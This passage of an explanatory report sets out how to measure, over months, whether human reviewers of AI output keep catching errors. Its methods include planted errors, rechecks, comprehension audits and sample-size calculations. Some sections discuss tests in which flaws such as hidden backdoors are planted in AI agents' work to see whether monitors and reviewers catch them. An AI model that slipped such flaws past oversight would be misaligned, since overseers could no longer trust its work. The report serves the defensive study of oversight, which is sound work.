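This compares two methods of oversight in ordinary use, which is rare, but users chose which method to use. The result also omits how often the software flagged each kind of session. If it flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking of the two methods. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product.

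In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for many users. These users now see fewer approval requests whether or not they have become more trusting, so a researcher can't simply extend the earlier trend in approvals. To measure changes in its users, a company would need to keep some of them on the same settings throughout.

### Which predictions could these records test?

Records of content moderation, code review and AI agent use all contain months of decisions but lack information about which decisions were right. That information would be easier to add to some of these records than to others.

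| | Content moderation | Review of AI-written code | Use of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the records contain | Removals, posts left up, audits, user reports and appeals | Approvals, comments, dates and reviewers' identities | Requests, approvals, interruptions and settings |
| What anyone knows about the truth | Experts' verdicts on samples, and a minimum number of errors from appeals and reports | Some defects that appear later | Some harm that people notice later |
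| Level of accuracy | Yes, if experts audit posts left up as well as removals | Only with a thorough second review of approved changes | Only with expert checks of approved actions |
| Ranking of reviewers | Yes, if experts audit enough of each person's decisions | Possibly, but projects differ in difficulty | Difficult, because people use agents for different work |
| Trend over time | Yes, if the audit's standards stay the same | Approvals now; accuracy only with data on defects | Behaviour now; accuracy only with expert checks |
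| Method comparison | Yes, if the platform assigns methods at random | Yes, if projects assign methods at random and measure defects | Yes, if the company assigns settings at random and measures harm |

Researchers would also need each person's score on a short test to check whether it predicts later performance. None of the public records of moderation, code review or agent use include such scores. Hata and colleagues used the first few tasks as a substitute, and a company could do the same with audited decisions from a reviewer's first week. This would show whether early performance on the job predicts later performance, but not whether a laboratory test with half the items faulty does.

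The records must also cover the same people over time. Another Anthropic analysis used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people over several months, an average of 1.7 sessions per person. Such a sample can describe how people use the agent, but 200 sessions from each of a few hundred people would show far more about how individuals change.

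## How can an oversight test be built to run for months?

Records of moderation, code review and AI agent use seldom contain the right answers or reviewers' scores on an earlier short test. A team can get both from a purpose-built study by giving reviewers a short test, then following them through months of work in which it has planted errors.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose part of such a test for companies whose AI agents do research. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' activity and count how many get past both its automated monitors and its human reviewers. Their employer, Apollo Research, has run similar tests on monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI, but they report that nobody has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

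### From a two-hour test to six months of work

Suppose a large insurer has 40 reviewers, who each check 100 AI-written summaries a day alongside other duties. It wants to test whether debate would catch more errors than its current procedure, in which one person compares each summary with the claim file.

1. All 40 reviewers take a two-hour test that includes both methods.
2. The team writes down what it expects to happen over the next six months.
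3. It assigns 20 reviewers at random to each method.
4. The reviewers do their ordinary work for six months, and the team plants an error in about 1% of the summaries.
5. The team compares its forecasts with the results.

| | Example of a forecast | Result to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Reviewers using the present procedure will catch 60% of errors | Their hit rate on planted errors over six months |
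| Ranking | Reviewers with higher test scores will catch more errors at work | Correlation between test scores and hit rates at work |
| Trend | The hit rate will be the same in the sixth month as in the first | Change in the hit rate between those months |
| Method comparison | Debate will lead by ten points | Gap between the two groups, early and late in the study |

Writing the forecasts down beforehand stops the team from choosing whichever comparison makes the test look good. Each forecast also needs a simple baseline, such as the raw test score. If the raw score is 80% and the forecast is 60%, the forecast is useful only if it turns out to be closer to the truth than 80%.

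The 60% comes from combining the test's d′ with an expected false-alarm rate of 3% at work. That calculation assumes that suspicion varies equally for faulty and sound items, which may be wrong. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found that baggage screening fits a different model better, in which z(hit rate) changes by only about 0.6 for each change of 1 in z(false-alarm rate). If the same were true of insurance summaries, the forecast would be

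z(hit rate at work) = 0.84 + 0.6 × (−1.88 + 1.28) = 0.48

This gives a hit rate of about 68% instead of 60%. The team can estimate the right slope from the short test by asking reviewers both how suspicious each summary seems and whether they would flag it.

### How airports plant threats

Airports already run a version of this test, called *threat image projection* (TIP), when they add fake weapons and bombs to X-ray images of bags. They typically do this to 1–4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added one. If so, the screener checks the bag again without the fake threat. If not, colleagues search the bag. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger,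 2005) adds that screeners who don't respond to a fake threat in time get a message saying they missed it.

Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To measure how consistently the scores separated good screeners from weaker ones, they split each screener's results into random halves and compared the halves. In the first six months, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 threats per screener, and a reliability of 0.9 required 357. The researchers consider 0.7 adequate for a first indication and 0.9 ideal when a score affects someone's job.

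By the last six months, the numbers needed had risen to 189 and 728. The average hit rate had reached about 90%, which left little room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images. Each of the airport's two TIP libraries held about 1,000 images, showing 250 objects from four angles. The average screener saw about 690 projected threats a year, so if the libraries had no objects in common, they would see each object about once every nine months. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

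The researchers also compared TIP scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited objects through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these objects. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the object, which would raise a 79% detection rate to about 85%. TIP scores therefore help rank screeners but overstate how often they catch real objects, because hit rates were higher for projected threats.

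### Planting errors in AI output

The team can plant an error in an insurance summary it has carefully checked by changing a date or removing an exclusion. It also needs to include some checked summaries without errors to measure false alarms, which usually can't be measured from airports' records.

Planted errors can look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners judge a sample of 600 threat image projection (TIP) images. In 34% of them, the screeners found visual flaws or implausible situations, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to look for such clues, their scores will rise even if they get no better at finding real weapons.

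Text can contain similar clues. An AI system that misreads the date of an accident may also misjudge whether the policy was in force. If the team changes only the date, the summary may contradict itself, and reviewers may notice the error without opening the claim file. The team can reduce this risk by adapting the AI system's own past mistakes to new summaries. It can then ask people outside the study to tell planted errors from natural ones. If they do better than chance, the planted errors need more work.

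Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that planted errors show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error the team chose to plant, so the team should include any rare kinds that matter, such as invented exclusions.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can make reviewers more willing to flag summaries. If 2% of summaries are naturally faulty, planting errors in another 1% raises prevalence by half. If one in 1,000 is naturally faulty, it raises prevalence elevenfold, and the hit rate on planted errors will probably be higher than reviewers would achieve without the planting. The team could measure this effect by planting errors in 0.5% of some reviewers' summaries and 2% of others'. Each reviewer's planting rate should stay constant throughout the study, because the effect of a change in prevalence could be mistaken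 for a change in the reviewer.

The team must also make sure nobody acts on a planted error. The software can keep the original summary and hold the altered one after review, whatever the reviewer decides. The original then goes to another reviewer. With an AI agent, the software should intercept a planted action after the user approves it, so that a test command to delete a database never runs. If the tracking system fails, the software should hold every affected item. The team should test these safeguards with harmless changes before planting anything serious, and keep planted errors out of the data it uses to train the AI system.

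Immediate feedback, as at airports, makes planted errors easier to remove, but it also shows reviewers what they missed, which ordinary AI review seldom does. A team that wants to predict accuracy in ordinary work should therefore withhold feedback until the study ends. If it plans to keep using planted errors for training, it should give feedback during the study too. However, Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a bag contains no projected threat may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

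### Rechecking, planted errors and comprehension audits

Besides planting errors, researchers can look for misses by reviewing a sample of the cases that nobody flagged, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends. The sample contains natural errors at their natural frequency, so the results need no adjustment for realism or prevalence. But if one summary in 1,000 is faulty and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, a second reviewer would have to read nearly 5,000 approved summaries, on average, to find each miss.

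Rechecking a small sample of approved summaries can be misleading. If 2% of summaries were faulty and reviewers approved everything unread, a manager who rechecked 100 would still have a 13% chance of finding no errors. Rechecking works better as a supplement to planted errors. A few thousand rechecked summaries could show whether reviewers miss far more natural errors than their scores on planted ones suggest.

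*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing whether people understand the AI work they are responsible for. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and study it before telling the people responsible. At a meeting, those people explain how it works and why they made their main decisions, without using AI to produce the answers. The auditors then grade their understanding as a pass, conditional pass or failure. After a failure, the company can't release any system that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

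If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The calculation is

1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99

But measuring a trend takes far more audits than finding one failure. Reliably detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 25% would take about 100 audits in each period, according to the usual sample-size formula. At 17 audits a quarter, each period would last about a year and a half. The audits would also have to be chosen at random for the trend to be meaningful, since auditors who look for suspicious work will find more failures as they get better at choosing.

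Audits and planted errors can produce different results for the same reviewer. An engineer who can explain a system's design perfectly may still approve a faulty change to it when busy, while another who doesn't understand the design may catch the fault by running a standard test. Audits are more useful where reviewers need to question the purpose of the work, because realistic errors are hard to plant in a research strategy.

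### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether a group's hit rate has fallen from 80% to 70%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a change when there was none. A standard formula gives the number of planted errors, n, needed in each period:

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

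With p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.7 and their average p = 0.75, the result is about 293 planted errors. A reviewer who checks 100 summaries a day, with errors planted in 1% of them, sees one planted error a day. A group of 20 reviewers would therefore need about 15 working days to see 293.

Waiting for natural errors would take far longer. If one summary in 1,000 is faulty, the group would have to review 293,000 summaries in each period, which would take 147 days. Someone would also have to check all of them to find out which were faulty.

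Comparing two methods takes more planted errors than following one group, because the 20 people using one method may simply be better than the 20 using the other. Repeated results from one person are partly redundant. If each reviewer sees m planted errors, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The airport's reliability figures imply a ρ of about 0.01 to 0.025. The spread of screeners' hit rates in Buser and colleagues' four-month airport study implies a ρ of at most about 0.04. The study's published figure of 0.13 doesn't fit this formula because it uses a log-odds scale and includes differences between sessions. Reviewers of AI output probably vary more than certified screeners, so 0.05 is a sensible cautious value.

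The table assumes 20 reviewers per method and one planted error per reviewer per day.

| Question | Planted errors needed | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Has one group's hit rate fallen from 80% to 70%? | 293 in each period | 15 in each period |
| Does one method catch 80% and the other 70%? | 450 per method if ρ = 0.025; 1,040 if ρ = 0.05 | 23 to 52 |
| Has the hit rate fallen by ten points with one method but stayed at 80% with the other? | About 540 per method in each period | 27 in each period |
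| Who are the better reviewers, with a reliability of 0.7? | 93 to 189 per reviewer, going by the airport data | 93 to 189 |

The figures for changes over time apply only if all reviewers change by similar amounts. If some improve by 20 points while others decline by 40, the study needs more reviewers, and planting more errors for the same reviewers won't make up for having too few.

Six months contain about 130 working days, which is enough to answer the first three questions. The ranking forecast is harder to test because that requires enough reviewers as well as precise measurements of each one. If the true correlation between test scores and performance at work is 0.34, the higher of the estimates for English mammogram readers, the team would need about 66 reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting it, even with perfect measurements.

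Some organisations review too few items for this design. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its staff review about 50 records of internal AI agent activity a week. Even if one record in ten contained a planted flaw, collecting 293 flawed records would take more than a year. Such an organisation would have to test its reviewers on cases outside their normal work.

### Working out why accuracy changed

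The hit rate may fall because reviewers have become careless, because the AI system's errors have become harder to spot, or because a storm has brought in many complicated claims. The team can build comparisons into the study that help to distinguish these causes.

| Comparison | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New AI output and saved output from the version in use at the start | Reviewers catch fewer errors only in the new output | The AI system's errors have become harder to spot |
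| Reviewers who started in different months, during the same week | Those who started earlier catch fewer errors | Reviewers decline with time in the job |
| A new method and a control group that keeps the present procedure | Both groups catch fewer errors | Something has affected everyone, such as a backlog |
| Review with and without an AI assistant | Reviewers catch fewer errors only without it | The assistant is hiding a loss of skill |

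To use saved output, the team stores several hundred summaries from the first week, with and without planted errors, and mixes some into the reviewers' work each later month. Reviewers might remember summaries they have already seen, so it is better to split the summaries at random into two sets. Half the reviewers see set A in the first month and set B in the sixth, and the others see them in the opposite order, so that differences in difficulty between the sets cancel out.

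Staggering reviewers' start dates helps separate the effects of experience from those of the calendar date, which increased together in Yu and colleagues' code review records. If half the insurer's reviewers start in January and half in March, the team can compare people in their fourth and second months during the same week in April. The team must assign start dates at random, since people who volunteer to go first may be keener.

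The AI assistant in the last row might mark doubtful statements in each summary. Gan and Gan recommend testing people with and without such an aid, and scoring the aid alone on the same cases. If the person and the aid supply independent evidence and the person uses both fully, their scores should combine as follows:

d′² together = d′² of the person alone + d′² of the aid alone

In Gan and Gan's example, a person working alone catches 50% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, so d′ is 1.645. The aid has a d′ of 2.5. Together they should reach

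√(1.645² + 2.5²) ≈ 2.99

This corresponds to catching about 91% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. If the person and the aid together catch only 75%, they may be missing the same errors, or the person may be relying too heavily on the aid.

A team that tests reviewers only with their usual assistant may not notice that the reviewers are losing skill. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that decide how much practice to give their staff. In the simulation, the organisation with the best automated checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked and 21.5% when it first failed. An organisation with a weaker checker kept its staff in practice and caught 86.8% while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions about costs and forgetting, but they show how large a loss could go undetected.

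To test for complacency, the team can vary the gaps between planted errors while keeping the total the same. Over four weeks, one group might see one planted error every working day, while another sees four a day in the first week and then none for three weeks. If people catch fewer errors after long gaps, the run of apparently good output has probably made them less careful.

The team can then estimate several influences together with a *mixed model*, which allows for repeated results from the same people:

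log-odds of catching an error = method + days since start + method × days since start + time on task + workload + time on task × workload + calendar month + reviewer + session

The term "method × days since start" measures whether accuracy changes faster under one method than the other. "Time on task" is the number of minutes since the session began, and its interaction with workload measures whether accuracy falls faster during a session when reviewers are busy. The reviewer and session terms account for differences in accuracy between reviewers and between sessions. The model should also let the trend differ between reviewers, or the average trend will look more certain than it is.

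Buser and colleagues used a similar model in their four-month airport study, but they included time of day instead of calendar month and analyzed their two groups separately. All the screeners began at the same time, so "days since start" also captured the change from winter to spring. Staggered start dates would let the insurer estimate the two effects separately.

The coefficients are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a catch to the chance of a miss. If the hit rate falls from 80% (log-odds of 1.39) to 70% (0.85) over 120 working days, the coefficient for days since start is about −0.0045 per working day.

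### When people leave or know they are being tested

Some reviewers will leave during a six-month study, which can change the average accuracy even if no individual's accuracy changes. Suppose ten reviewers catch 90% of errors and ten catch 70%, for an average of 80%. If five of the weaker reviewers leave, the average rises to about 83%. To avoid mistaking this for improvement, the team should compare early and late results for the same people, ask those who are leaving to take a short test first, and record why they left.

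Excluding people after random assignment can cause the same problem. The four-month airport study assigned screeners at random but analysed only the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. If the longer sessions had discouraged some screeners from attending, those who remained in that group would no longer be comparable with the control group.

Reviewers may also be more careful because they know that someone is testing them. Pistillo and colleagues say this probably makes tests with planted flaws overstate how many real flaws people catch. The insurer can tell reviewers that it plants errors without revealing where or how often. Secret testing is a poor solution, since employees have a reasonable claim to know how their employer measures them and will probably find out anyway. The insurer can also exclude the first few weeks from its main analysis, since reviewers are most likely to be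 thinking about the study then.

If reviewers' awareness wears off over the months, the hit rate will fall for that reason alone. An insurer that intends to plant errors permanently can include this fall in its forecast, because the same thing would happen in normal use. Forecasting is harder for an insurer that plans to stop after the study, because its reviewers may become less careful once the planted errors end. Rechecking a large sample of approvals from before and after that point would help measure the difference.

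Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores, which gives screeners a reason to learn what fake threats look like. The insurer will learn more about ordinary review if reviewers' pay doesn't depend on catching planted errors during the study.

### What existing designs offer

The ROCS trial (Recall and detection Of breast Cancer in Screening) is a model for collecting research data during ordinary work. *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* (Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues, 2022) describes how 21 Dutch radiologists rated the mammograms they read in normal sessions between March and June 2019. After each case, the radiologist swiped across a coloured bar on a tablet at a point between "normal" and "malignant". A webcam photographed the case number on a separate monitor, so the researchers didn't have to modify certified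 medical software. In a pilot session of 164 cases, using the tablet slowed one radiologist by about 8%.

The researchers planned the trial because a laboratory study had given a poor forecast. That study had predicted that the Dutch programme would find 4.52 cancers per 1,000 women if it recalled 2% of them. In 2011, the programme recalled 2.14% and found 6.3 per 1,000. Sechopoulos and colleagues think the earlier study's artificial setting may explain the difference, although the programme had also switched to digital mammography.

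ROCS uses real patients and adds no cancers, so prevalence is natural and the decisions have real consequences. However, the right answers are known only after one year of follow-up for women the radiologists recalled and two years for the others. The trial collected 42,215 ratings, but at the programme's usual detection rate each radiologist would have found only about 11 cancers. The trial aimed to study the group's average and has enough data for that, but 11 cancers each are too few to rank radiologists or track one person's hit rate from March to June.

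An AI oversight team could copy the swipe and have reviewers rate every summary. The team might then see within days that reviewers had become less suspicious in general, well before it had enough planted errors to measure a fall in the hit rate.

A team could use the scalable oversight benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues to score human reviewers every month. The score measures how much an oversight method favours truthful AI systems over lying ones. The benchmark itself doesn't measure change over time, and its small trial used 100 school-level maths questions and no human judges.

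Complacency can lower the score without changing accuracy. Suppose reviewers at first give true answers a probability of 0.8 and false ones 0.6, for a score of ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.29. Six months later, they give 0.95 and 0.90, and the score is 0.05. If they accept any answer they consider more likely than not, they accept everything both times. With an AI system that is right 98% of the time, their accuracy stays at 98%, although they have almost stopped distinguishing true answers from false ones. Because such a system gives few false answers, the team would still have to plant some to calculate the score.

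No published benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure the accuracy of the same human overseers over several weeks. The closest in length is *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of how interface design affects oversight as a job. It notes that most experiments on how people work with AI are short laboratory studies, and cites a year-long study of AI in radiation oncology as an exception. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls for long-term studies because real oversight happens over repeated sessions. Gan and Gan propose a long-term study that would combine records of people's practice with repeated tests of how well they find errors.

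### Cheaper versions for a small team

A team of ten can run a useful test without software for planting errors. It could prepare 200 summaries, half of them faulty, and split them at random into two tests. Five reviewers take test A now and test B after three months of ordinary work, and the other five take them in the opposite order. Each round produces 500 decisions about faulty summaries, enough to detect a ten-point fall in the group's average accuracy if everyone changes by a similar amount. Each person spends about four hours on the exercise.

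This retest would show whether reviewers can still recognise errors when they know they are being tested, but not whether they look as carefully during routine work. It is also too imprecise to follow individuals. Gan and Gan calculate that even with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, a person's d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, so a drop from 2.1 to 1.9 could easily be chance.

The next step up is for a colleague to plant errors by hand. They could alter one summary per reviewer per day, keep the originals in a spreadsheet, and restore them before anyone uses the altered versions. Ten reviewers would see about 200 planted errors a month. If the team only needs to detect a large fall in accuracy, from 80% to 60%, it needs about 81 planted errors in each test period, which ten reviewers would get through in about eight working days. The team could run one test period every three months and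 plant nothing in between, but it shouldn't announce the dates.

If reviewers use an AI assistant, the team can switch it off for one morning a month and plant a few errors then. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults people catch unaided, as well as tracking their catch rate over time. With ten reviewers and three planted errors each, one morning gives 30 results, so the team would need to combine about three mornings to detect even a 20-percentage-point fall in the catch rate.

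A team that can run only one of these should choose the retest if it is worried about reviewers losing skills, or the planted errors if it is worried about inattention. A small team choosing between two review methods could alternate them weekly, with planted errors throughout, and compare each reviewer's results under both. But habits from one week may carry over into the next, and alternating weeks can't show how either method would perform after six months of continuous use.
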